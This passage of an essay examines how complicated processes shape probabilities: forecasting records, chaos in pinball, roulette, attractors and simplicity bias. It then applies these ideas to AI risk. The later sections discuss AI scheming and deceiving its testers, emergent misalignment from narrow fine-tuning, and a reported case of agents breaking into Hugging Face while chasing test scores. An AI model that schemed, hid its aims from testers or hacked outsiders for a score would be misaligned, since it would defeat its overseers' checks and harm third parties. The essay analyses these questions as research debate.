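A good record on other questions cannot show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate very rare dangers for a lifetime without anybody noticing. This is a serious problem when the choice is between 1% and one in a million. It is less serious when the choice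 is between 10% and 50%, because much shorter records can reveal a bias there, although a record on elections may still be a poor guide to forecasts about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is (the fallback). The formula for model uncertainty needs both. They are too pessimistic about the first, since people can count how often similar arguments have turned out to be flawed. Their view of the second is close to that of Ord and colleagues.

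They also suggest that published estimates of AI risk may be too high, partly because people who think AI is powerful are more likely to study it. That may be a good reason to give those estimates less weight. But if no estimate has a sound basis, a low one doesn't either. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty should also make them less sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

### What a decision requires

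People who decline to give a probability still have to act. Jaynes opens with a result from decision theory. A person can first rule out every option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Given the data and how bad each kind of mistake would be, the choice among the remaining options then depends only on the starting probabilities. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky similarly says people's plans show that they treat some futures as more likely than others, whether or not they admit it.

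If a government can spend $1 billion on a precaution that is sure to prevent a possible loss of $100 billion, and money is all that matters, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 1%. A range from 0.73% to 15.7% doesn't settle the question, because it includes values on both sides of 1%. The government still has to buy the precaution or go without it, so it has to act as if the probability were either above 1% or below it.

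But the purchase doesn't commit the government to any particular figure above 1%. If the range had been 2% to 16%, everyone could have agreed to buy the precaution without settling on a number. So to make a decision, people have to weigh possibilities only as finely as that decision requires. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* adds that possibilities nobody can conceive of seldom help anyone decide what to do, though somebody who takes them seriously should spend more on preparing for the unexpected.

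Philosophers who think that probabilities should be precise often object to ranges with a pair of bets. One pays $60 if an event happens and costs $40 if it doesn't, and the other pays $60 if it doesn't happen and costs $40 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $20. But someone who puts the event's probability between 30% and 70%, and who takes only bets with an expected profit at every probability in that range, will refuse each bet when it is offered alone. Defenders of ranges can naturally reply that a sensible person considers the bets together. That works if the person knows that the second bet is coming, but governments often don't know what they will have to decide next.

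Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. This rule excludes any policy whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of extinction, however likely extinction may be, because such a policy would be worthless if the risk were negligible. For those policies, the rule gives the same answer as a probability of zero, so it doesn't avoid the choice of a number. They do have a political argument for caution, which is that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

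## Whether complicated processes scatter outcomes or gather them

A little knowledge of how a process works is sometimes enough to give a probability, though ignorance alone isn't. A person who has no idea how hard a croupier will spin a roulette wheel can still say that each pocket's chance is close to its share of the rim. The woman and the man in the opening conversation both call the future messy, but some messy processes spread outcomes out, as a roulette wheel does, while others lead to the same place from almost any start.

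### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) reduces the game to three round disks at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. The ball moves at a constant speed, and the player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm.

Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, towards a disk. Because the disk is round, they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. If they hit near the middle, their new directions differ by an angle of about 2d/R, so after crossing the gap they are about (2L/R) × d apart, which is five times the original distance. A glancing hit separates them even more. So after N bounces, an error in the ball's starting position is at least 5<sup>N</sup> times as large.

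An atom-sized error in the ball's starting position, 10<sup>-10</sup> metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Heninger adds that quantum mechanics rules out doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. With an error of a tenth of a millimetre, the ball becomes unpredictable after four bounces, so a millionfold improvement in precision adds only eight more. This differs from Wolfram's computational irreducibility because the geometry is easy and only the exact starting point is unknown.

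Heninger's figures also imply that the chaos makes a long run unlikely: nobody can predict the ball's path, but it will almost certainly escape soon. To stay in play, the ball must hit one of the other two disks after each bounce, and the range of starting positions that leads to any particular sequence of disks shrinks at least fivefold each time. With two disks to hit, each further bounce keeps at most about two fifths of the remaining starting positions in play. After 12 more bounces, at most about one in 60,000 is left.

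### Prediction and control

Heninger concludes that people who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently, and that this would limit even a superintelligence. He acknowledges that some people are very good at pinball, but says they do well by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball.

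Critics thought this explanation undid his conclusion. In the forum discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern, who says professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. Control often needs far less precision than prediction. Suppose a machine could see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre or a little more before the next nudge removed it, and the machine could keep this up for a thousand bounces. Gwern's own example is a fusion reactor, whose hot plasma would escape within milliseconds if fast controllers didn't keep correcting it.

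*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. The post's example of control is a double pendulum, which swings chaotically when left alone but stands upright if somebody vibrates it fast enough.

Gwern also argues that a system that is extremely sensitive at some points must be insensitive at others. A commenter at Understanding AI repeats this argument in reply to a sceptic about superintelligence. It holds for a whole pinball machine, with its ramps and flippers, but not between Heninger's disks, where every bounce magnifies errors at least fivefold. The sceptic may well be right that no AI will ever forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. But although a ball that nobody touches is unlikely to stay in play for a thousand bounces, that outcome becomes ordinary if somebody can keep correcting the ball's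 course.

### The spun wheel

Sensitivity to small differences can make probabilities easier to work out. Henri Poincaré gave the original argument, which philosophers now call the method of arbitrary functions. Bouleau (2021) writes in *The Principle of Arbitrary Functions and Error Structures* that Poincaré used it to explain why the numbers in roulette are equally likely and why small planets are evenly spread around the zodiac. Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s, and Strevens follows Hopf's version in *Probability Out Of Determinism*.

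Suppose a wheel has 100 equal sectors, one of them gold, so the gold sector spends 1% of each full turn under the pointer. The croupier's pushes make the wheel turn between 20 and 30 times, and stronger pushes are more likely, with the probability rising steadily from zero at 20 turns to a peak at 30. This favours some sectors only slightly, because the probability changes little over any single turn. Neighbouring sectors therefore get almost equal amounts, and the small differences can't add up to much.

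The table shows the gold sector's chance when the same lopsided pattern of pushes covers different numbers of turns. The lowest and highest figures are for the gold sector's worst and best starting positions.

| Pushes vary over | Lowest chance of gold | Highest chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 10 turns | 0.90% | 1.10% |
| 100 turns | 0.99% | 1.01% |

Strevens calls a process microconstant if, within any small range of starting conditions, the same proportion leads to a given result. He calls that proportion the strike ratio. If a third of a spinning wheel's sectors are red, the strike ratio for red is one third, and the probability of red is also one third for practically any smooth distribution of spin speeds.

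The method can fail, because a croupier with a very steady hand might produce only speeds that end on gold, and a wheel that wobbles may not be microconstant. Hopf pointed out that the faster the wheel spins, the less smooth the spread of speeds has to be, until at infinite speed the requirement almost disappears. Strevens answers that people spin real wheels at ordinary speeds, so only what happens at those speeds matters. He concludes that the probability depends on both the mechanics and the fact that the speeds croupiers produce over a long series of spins are smoothly spread.

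The wheel supports the man's reply in the opening conversation. A sector that covers 1% of the rim has a 1% chance, and spinning harder doesn't raise its chance above that. But this compares the sector's chance with its share of the rim, and the woman may be comparing it with an earlier forecast. If the croupier pushes the wheel so feebly that it will plainly stop on the far side, the chance of gold is close to zero, and a hard spin raises it to 1%. If the croupier has aimed at gold and usually hits it, a hard spin lowers the chance to 1%. Thorough mixing moves any forecast to the sector's share of the rim, whether the forecast started above or below it.

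Applying this to the future of a civilisation would first require choosing a base measure to serve as the rim, and the method of arbitrary functions doesn't provide one.

### Attractors

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and stops at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, a state that a process ends in from many starting points. Bumps on the bowl's surface may make the marble's path very hard to predict, but it will still stop at the bottom as long as none of them can trap it.

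Whether a process scatters outcomes or gathers them can depend on a single number. The logistic map, which the biologist Robert May popularised in the 1970s, is a simple model of an animal population. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is μx(1 − x), where μ is a fixed number between 0 and 4. With μ at 2, a population that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.18, 0.30, 0.42, 0.49 and then 0.50, where it stays. Any other starting population between 0 and 1 also settles at 0.50. With μ at 4, populations that start at 0.1 and 0.101 are at 0.40 and 0.80 after eight years.

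Suppose somebody's favoured outcome is a population within 0.01 of one half in the distant future.

| Setting μ | What happens | Chance of the favoured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Settles at 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | Settles at 1/2 | 100% |
| 4 | Never settles (chaos) | About 1.3% |

The target covers 2% of the range from 0 to 1, but under full chaos only 1.3% of outcomes land in it. About 9% land in the lowest 2% of the range, because a tiny population takes several years to recover. Scattering can therefore be uneven, and the probability of a narrow outcome can differ from the fraction of the range it covers. Convergence doesn't always favor the target either, since outcomes may converge somewhere else, as the row for a setting of 1.5 shows.

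Evolution also gathers outcomes. Dolphins, sharks and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have much the same shape, though their ancestors looked quite different, because fast swimmers benefit from being streamlined. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Natural selection may not be the only cause of such patterns, because random mutations produce some forms far more often than others. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds that this bias can outweigh selection in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer to illustrate evolution.

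People gather outcomes on purpose when they steer. A skilled pinball player brings the ball back to the flippers from many positions, much as the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl. The bowl's shape fixes where the marble stops, but the result of steering depends on what the person wants and how well they can correct mistakes.

### Processes that favour simple results

A process can heavily favour some results without friction, selection or anyone steering it. If a monkey types 1,000 characters at random, "01" repeated 500 times is exactly as likely as any other text of that length. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the repeated "01" is a far more likely output than any particular patternless text of the same length, because a very short program prints it and the monkey has to type only that program by chance.

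The Kolmogorov complexity of a result, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that a random program produces a given result with a probability of roughly 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves that probability. His theorem applies to a computer that can run any program, and no method can calculate K for every result.

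Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker rule for ordinary processes that turn inputs into outputs. If somebody picks inputs at random, the probability of an output x has an approximate ceiling:

P(x) ≲ 2<sup>−aK̃(x) − b</sup>

Here K̃ is an estimate of the output's complexity, based on how far a compression program can shrink a description of it, and a and b are constants that depend on the process. In one example, the folding of RNA molecules 55 letters long, a is 0.32, so ten more bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about nine. More than half of all RNA sequences of that length fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. In a model of a biological clock with 15 adjustable parameters, half of the settings produce 2% of the possible rhythms.

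The rule holds only when there are many more inputs than outputs and the process itself follows rules that stay simple as the outputs get longer. To show what happens otherwise, Dingle and colleagues filled a 32-by-32 grid at random with the numbers 1 and −1 and used it to convert inputs into outputs. More than half of the inputs again led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but those outputs were no simpler than the rest. Which outputs were most common depended on the details of the grid. A complicated process can thus make a few results far more likely than others, but someone who doesn't know the details can't tell which ones.

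The rule only sets an upper limit on how likely a result is, so a simple result may still be rare. Even where each simple result is more likely than each complex one, simple results may not be more likely as a group. Suppose one simple result has a 1% chance and a million complex ones share the other 99% equally. The simple result is about 10,000 times as likely as any particular complex one, but there is a 99% chance that the result will be complex.

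Later studies have found simplicity bias in many more systems, including neural networks, and have also found its limits. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains that outcomes far below the ceiling account for little of the total probability because they come from unusually simple inputs, and most inputs are complex. In *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) turned the logistic map's populations into strings of 0s and 1s, based on whether each was below one half. When they chose μ at random between 0 and 4, simple strings dominated and the probabilities closely followed the predicted ceiling, but the bias vanished when they fixed μ at 4. They caution that they haven't proved the theory explains the pattern. In *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic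 map* (2024), measurement noise gradually weakened the bias.

Biological tests have given mixed results. In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) tried a related formula for the chance that a mutation turns one form into another, using five models, including one of how ringed seals' teeth develop. The formula gave useful estimates, but it rarely passed all three of their tests for the same model. In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) simulated cubes that stick together according to random rules. The chance of building a given shape fell roughly exponentially with the information needed to specify its assembly. A row of four cubes needs more information than a square of four with the same symmetry, because assembling the square can reuse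 rules more effectively. They also note that for some kinds of RNA, the calculated probabilities closely match how often each shape occurs in nature.

Applying the rule directly to forecasts about civilisation would be a mistake. K̃ measures the complexity of one exact output, so simplicity bias doesn't make catastrophe likely just because, as Cowen remarked, one word can describe it. "Boom" covers countless different outputs, and "humanity survives" is just as short and covers countless others. Also, no one has shown that history meets the rule's conditions.

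### Spread and target

A small calculation can test both the woman's claim and the man's. Suppose the results of some process follow a bell curve, and the favoured outcome is a result within 1 unit of zero. The spread in the table is the standard deviation.

| Centre of the results | Spread | Chance of the favoured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0 | 2 | 38% |
| 0 | 10 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | Practically 0 |
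| 10 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.8% |

When the results centre on the target, more disorder can only lower the chance of hitting it, so someone who has aimed well should lower their estimate if they learn that the process is more disordered than they thought. When the results centre 10 units away, more disorder raises the chance at first, because a precise process would miss every time. So the woman is sometimes right that disorder makes an unlikely outcome more likely, and the man is wrong if he says it never can.

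But more spread helps only up to a point. With the centre 10 units away, the chance peaks at 4.8%, when the spread is also about 10. Beyond that, more spread sends results past the target more often than onto it. For the same reason, the earlier bet on a vote share between 50% and 50.1% could never have more than a 0.4% chance of winning.

A forecast of 1%, like the one in the opening conversation, could be on either side of the peak. If the centre is 10 units from the target, a spread of about 4 gives the target a chance of roughly 1%, and so does a spread of about 80. Doubling the first spread raises the chance to 4.6%, while doubling the second halves it to 0.5%. Two people could therefore agree on the 1% and on how much messier the world is than the forecaster assumed, and still be right to revise the forecast in opposite directions.

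Moving the centre towards the target raises the chance of hitting it more than adding disorder does. Moving it to within 5 units of the target doubles the highest possible chance to 9.7%, and moving it onto the target while keeping the spread at 0.5 raises the chance to 95%.

The 4.8% limit is for a bell curve, but other curves with a single central peak don't allow a much higher chance. If the curve is symmetrical and falls away on both sides of 10, the chance can't exceed 1 in 11, because eleven stretches as wide as the target fit side by side between −1 and 21, and none of the others can be less likely than the target. To beat that limit without moving the centre, there has to be a second place where results gather. If half of all surprises sent the process into a bowl with its lowest point on the target, the favoured outcome would have about a 50% chance. Anyone who expects this has to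 say what forms the bowl. For Wolfram's former farm workers, it was the search for wages and profits.

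## Whether AI training hits a small target

People who hope for a good outcome from advanced AI can point to training as the process that would steer AI toward it. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, have it produce an answer, score the answer, and change each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, until the network performs well, rather than writing the AI's goals as lines of code. A good outcome here would be an AI that still treats people well when it is far more capable and nobody is scoring it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this outcome is narrow and that training will miss it.

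### Tastes that evolution did not intend

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and food helped with that. But our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Evolution could easily link the taste of sugar to pleasure, whereas giving people a concept of health and a desire for it would have taken far more genetic change. So people came to want tasty food, which was usually nutritious at the time. Now that they can manufacture any food they like, the tastiest things in the shops are bad for them.

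Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce similar stand-ins, or proxies, because it strengthens whatever improves the score soonest. The scores can also be ambiguous. People who rate a chatbot's answers tend to reward both help and flattery, so "help the user" and "make the user say you helped" both fit the ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares think this partly explains why some chatbots have flattered users who were losing touch with reality.

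*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours, its owner's approving looks, or a mixture of all three. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a much cleverer AI that could change its surroundings.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for $1, to put one of your chromosomes into a million of next year's babies, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,739 children. Nearly half of the roughly 1,500 respondents refused. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, but the result would be hard to explain if people simply wanted to spread their genes.

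Yudkowsky and Soares treat complication as a reason to expect an unusual result. They describe several ways training could go wrong, but they care less about any one of them than about their general expectation that things will "get complex and go off the rails". Like the woman in the opening conversation, they need a further premise, in their case that many sets of drives would pass the training and very few would be good for people if the AI became superintelligent.

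The history of human tastes supports the first half of that premise better than the second. It shows that a selection process can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for, but it is a single case and doesn't show how far a trained AI's wants would stray. Human tastes were also partly predictable. Yudkowsky has said that an alien who studied our evolution might expect us to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Somebody has since made the dish and found it surprisingly good. The alien would have missed ice cream but correctly predicted a taste for fat, sugar and salt.

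### Selecting for the target

One critic of the pessimists, a computational physicist, proposes a "bullseye framework" in which the safe AIs form a small bullseye on a board of all possible AIs. An AI chosen at random would almost certainly miss it, but developers build a system, see what it does and change it. They would soon fix or discard an AI that screamed profanities at everyone, for example. Development may therefore end with a safe AI even if it starts with a dangerous one. Pessimists reply that developers may not push hard enough toward safety, partly because an AI could deceive them.

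The critic applies the same reasoning to AIs' abilities. For humanity to die out, an AI must be able to defeat everyone as well as want to, and most possible AIs would be too weak. Every living person is a general intelligence, and none of them could conquer the world alone. Here each side uses the argument the other made about goals. The optimist points out that dangerous AIs are rare among the possibilities, and the pessimist answers that developers are deliberately making AIs more powerful. Anyone who says that developers' efforts matter more than rarity in one case has to explain why the same isn't true in the other.

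Selection can find a rare safe AI if developers use several tests whose errors are independent. Suppose only one candidate AI in 1,000 is safe, every safe one passes a test, and 1% of the unsafe ones pass it too. A candidate that passes has a 9.1% chance of being safe. If it also passes a second, independent test with the same pass rates, the chance rises to 91%, and a third such test raises it to 99.9%. But suppose the unsafe systems that pass do so because they can detect when they are being tested. They will pass later tests too, so the chance will stay at 9.1% however many tests the developers run.

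Selection can therefore hit a very small target if the tests catch different failures. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions the comparison between AI training and evolution because no engineer could pause natural selection, devise test cases and make changes. It adds that evolution didn't have to produce something that customers would buy and that complied with European law.

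The target may also be larger than the pessimists assume. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ, so good values fill a region rather than a single point. An AI with values in that region might be no worse for you than a future run by other people. Training would then have to get close enough, and Grace says nobody knows how close that is.

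Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one part, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies with the example of computer-generated faces. A face without a nose also looks wrong, and a child drawing from memory makes that mistake, but Grace points out that a network trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever does. One of the generated faces Grace had seen was made of neon green goo, but almost none of the others were badly malformed.

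This is a good objection to the idea that every small error must be disastrous. It is less reassuring about motives, because they are harder to check than a generated face, where anyone can see whether the nose is missing. An AI could also learn an accurate picture of human values without acting on them, as a con artist may understand his victims. Grace allows that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the intended values, and concedes that its real values could be almost anything.

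### Counting networks

A counting argument infers how probable a property is from how many possibilities have it. The best-known one about AI appears in Carlsmith's report on what he calls scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. An AI with almost any long-term goal might do this, whereas only a few goals would make an AI value good behaviour for its own sake. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and without other information one might expect training to produce one.

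Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A network that gets the 992 right could answer the rest with any combination of those sums, and the share of combinations that gets even half of them right is so small that mathematical software rounds it to zero. If training picked a combination at random, the network would memorise its 992 problems and fail on nearly everything else, but real networks do learn to add.

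Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that the bad networks exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new examples, and the resulting networks scored almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on anything else. Their weights were often quite close to those of good networks, but ordinary training instead produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

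Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference. They say that without it there is little reason to fear scheming, and they put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

The blogger SE Gyges makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Counting Arguments and AI*, comparing their argument to one creationists make. Creationists calculate the chance that a working protein would assemble itself at random, ignoring that evolution makes new proteins through small changes to old ones. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges says AI developers also start from existing systems and human-written text, so most of the minds that could exist in theory are irrelevant.

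Gyges quotes the book's claim that an AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and argues that "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison of the sizes of two sets. Yudkowsky has encouraged this reading by writing that any claim about all minds that can be described in a million bits has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> chances to be false. But the argument about taste describes how a selection process comes to reward a proxy, not a random draw of minds. Such a process could make strange goals likely, but the example of human tastes is far from enough to show that good ones are "vanishingly unlikely".

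One objection in the forum discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay was that they had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, and many different settings of those numbers can give exactly the same answers. One commenter compared a network to a one-megabyte computer file, which has eight million bits. If a table of memorised answers takes up half the file, the other four million bits can be anything, so there are 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> such files. If a program of 8,000 bits can work out the answers, 7,992,000 bits are free, so there are 2<sup>7,992,000</sup> such files. By this count, files that work out the answers from a rule vastly outnumber those that store them in a table.

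The counting argument for memorisation fails because it counts the wrong thing, and a better counting argument gives the right answer. So counting arguments can work, but this doesn't show that the one about scheming does. For that, someone would have to show that more settings of a network produce schemers than produce honest systems, and nobody has done the count. Until someone does, Belrose and Pope's supporters can fairly ask why the argument should persuade anyone.

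Carlsmith replied with a story about a man called Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town that has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, you should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Then you learn that on another day he played golf, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have led you to expect a cinema instead, but that mistake is no reason to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Carlsmith agrees that knowing what Bob likes would soon outweigh the count, and that the same goes for knowing what training favours.

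He also says that Belrose and Pope left out two arguments for scheming that take the path of training into account. In one, an AI picks up a proxy goal early, later comes to understand its situation, and then behaves well to protect that goal. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's account of taste, so someone who rejects every counting argument still has to answer it.

A network that has only memorised its answers will fail on new questions, but a competent schemer would answer them correctly. Networks' success on new questions is therefore strong evidence against memorisation but much weaker evidence against scheming. On the other hand, scheming requires planning and an understanding of one's own situation, which memorisation does not. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its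 behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape.

Belrose and Pope need positive reasons to defend a figure as low as 0.1%, because refuting an argument for a high probability only removes that argument, and a forecaster must then base the estimate on something else. They say themselves that they give their reasons "very briefly", and these reasons support a low estimate better than they support 0.1% specifically.

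### Simple does not mean benign

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Chris Mingard and colleagues, 2025) studied small networks that give a yes or no answer to each string of seven 0s and 1s. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions, or ways of answering all of them. Setting a network's internal numbers at random, many times over, produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. Drawing the numbers from a wider spread weakened this bias, and the trained networks then did worse at learning simple rules.

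Random settings are relevant to training because of an earlier study, in which Mingard and other colleagues found that gradient descent produces each function about as often as a random draw from the settings that fit the training data. Training in these experiments therefore resembles a random draw, but from a space of settings mostly taken up by simple functions. In the terms used earlier, the base measure belongs on the network's settings, not on its possible behaviours.

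Suppose that a simple rule has one chance in 1,000 before training, and that all 2<sup>128</sup> functions share the remaining probability equally. Training the network on 20 examples of the rule raises the rule's probability to 99.9%, because only about one function in a million fits all 20 by luck. More than 10<sup>32</sup> functions still fit the examples, so someone who only counted functions would wrongly conclude that the network had almost no chance of learning the right one.

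The examples make the rule likely only by ruling out nearly every other rule. If two rules both fit every example, more examples of the same kind don't change their relative probability. Suppose that "please the person giving the rating" takes ten fewer bits to specify than "help that person", and that each extra bit halves a rule's probability. The first rule would then be about 1,000 times as likely as the second, both after 20 examples and after a billion. That ratio would change if there were examples in which raters rewarded the most helpful answer even though it was unwelcome.

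Nobody knows how many bits such goals would take inside a real network. Some pessimists argue that simplicity favours scheming, since a schemer can behave well in training whatever its goal is and so can have a very simple one. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no clear meaning here unless somebody says which language the description is in. Carlsmith also thinks the argument is weak, because a schemer has to do extra thinking to keep up the pretence, and this may outweigh the advantage of a simple goal. Mingard's experiments can't show who is right, because a network that sorts strings of seven digits has no goals.

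There is also evidence that training results vary less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They write in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ if developers trained it twice. Felix Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that one can usually change the numbers in one trained network gradually into those of a network from a separate run, with good performance all the way. This suggests that different runs often find versions of much the same solution. If so, developers could study what a training method does before relying on it. But a method can produce the same bad result every time, such as flattery when raters reward it.

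### What narrow training did to broad behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could change its behaviour in unrelated areas. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were what the team called misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

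The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model's other answers stayed normal, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the change. The most likely explanation is that an assistant that secretly sabotages its users' code resembles many other malicious characters in the text the model first learned from, and that training strengthened the whole pattern of malicious behavior.

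Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and both sides can cite it. Nobody had asked for an AI that wanted to enslave people, and the result surprised the researchers, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But the model came to sound like a film villain rather than acquiring a goal picked at random from all possible goals. In this experiment, the complications of training produced a kind of behaviour that people could recognise, which fits Gyges's claim that human writing shapes what developers can reach. It would still be dangerous to put an AI that behaved this way in charge of the world.

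In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced a stronger version of the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona" accompanied the bad behaviour. They could restore a model's good behaviour by training it on only a few hundred harmless examples.

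In all of these studies the researchers chose harmful training data, and the models displayed their new attitudes to anyone who asked. The results show that a small intervention can move a model far from what its developers wanted, and that another can bring it back. They are much weaker evidence about a system with a reason and the ability to hide its attitudes, because the researchers' only evidence that their correction had worked was what the models said and did afterwards.

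### Failures outside the laboratory

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had deliberately trained them to misbehave. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring worked rather than stealing the answers.

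If METR is right, the agents' aim was not especially alien. A system rewarded in training for high scores might well come to pursue them, much as people acquired a taste for sugar. The incident therefore supports what Yudkowsky and Soares argue about proxies, and it shows that even an ordinary-looking proxy can lead an AI to harm outsiders. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have no use for people. Investigators also have to infer motives from what agents wrote and did, and one incident can't show how often such motives arise.

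A study from the same month is more encouraging about correction. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, which are AI systems that do research, had mitigated all ten of the failures the study targeted. But ten is a small sample. A method that worked on only 74% of such failures would still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily remove it, and somebody has to identify a failure before anyone can target it.

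The value of all this evidence for more capable systems depends on whether they will resemble the ones people can already study. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they won't, and compare relying on tests of weaker systems to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus answers that they don't make clear why weak systems should be so sharply separated from dangerous ones. If the ability to deceive testers grows gradually, developers are likely to catch some clumsy attempts first and can learn from them, using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. If it arrives suddenly, developers may see the first system that can pass every test while hiding its aims as their most successful one.

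## How people judge complicated futures, and how their forecasts have fared

Nobody has a superintelligent AI to test, so anyone estimating how one would turn out has to imagine it. People do the same with most future wars, elections and inventions. Psychologists have found that the probability people give to an imagined event depends heavily on how the event is described.

### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

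In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. By the conjunction rule, the second forecast can't be more probable than the first. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, according to *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983).

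The forecasters also gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students in Canada gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people first judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure pulls up their estimate of both happening.

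The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the result to futurists, whose added details make a prediction sound more plausible but actually make it less probable. That is fair, but the Istanbul experiment doesn't show that the higher estimates were the mistaken ones. The two averages can't both be right, but different people answered the two questions, and those who read only about diplomatic relations may have estimated too low because they didn't think of Poland.

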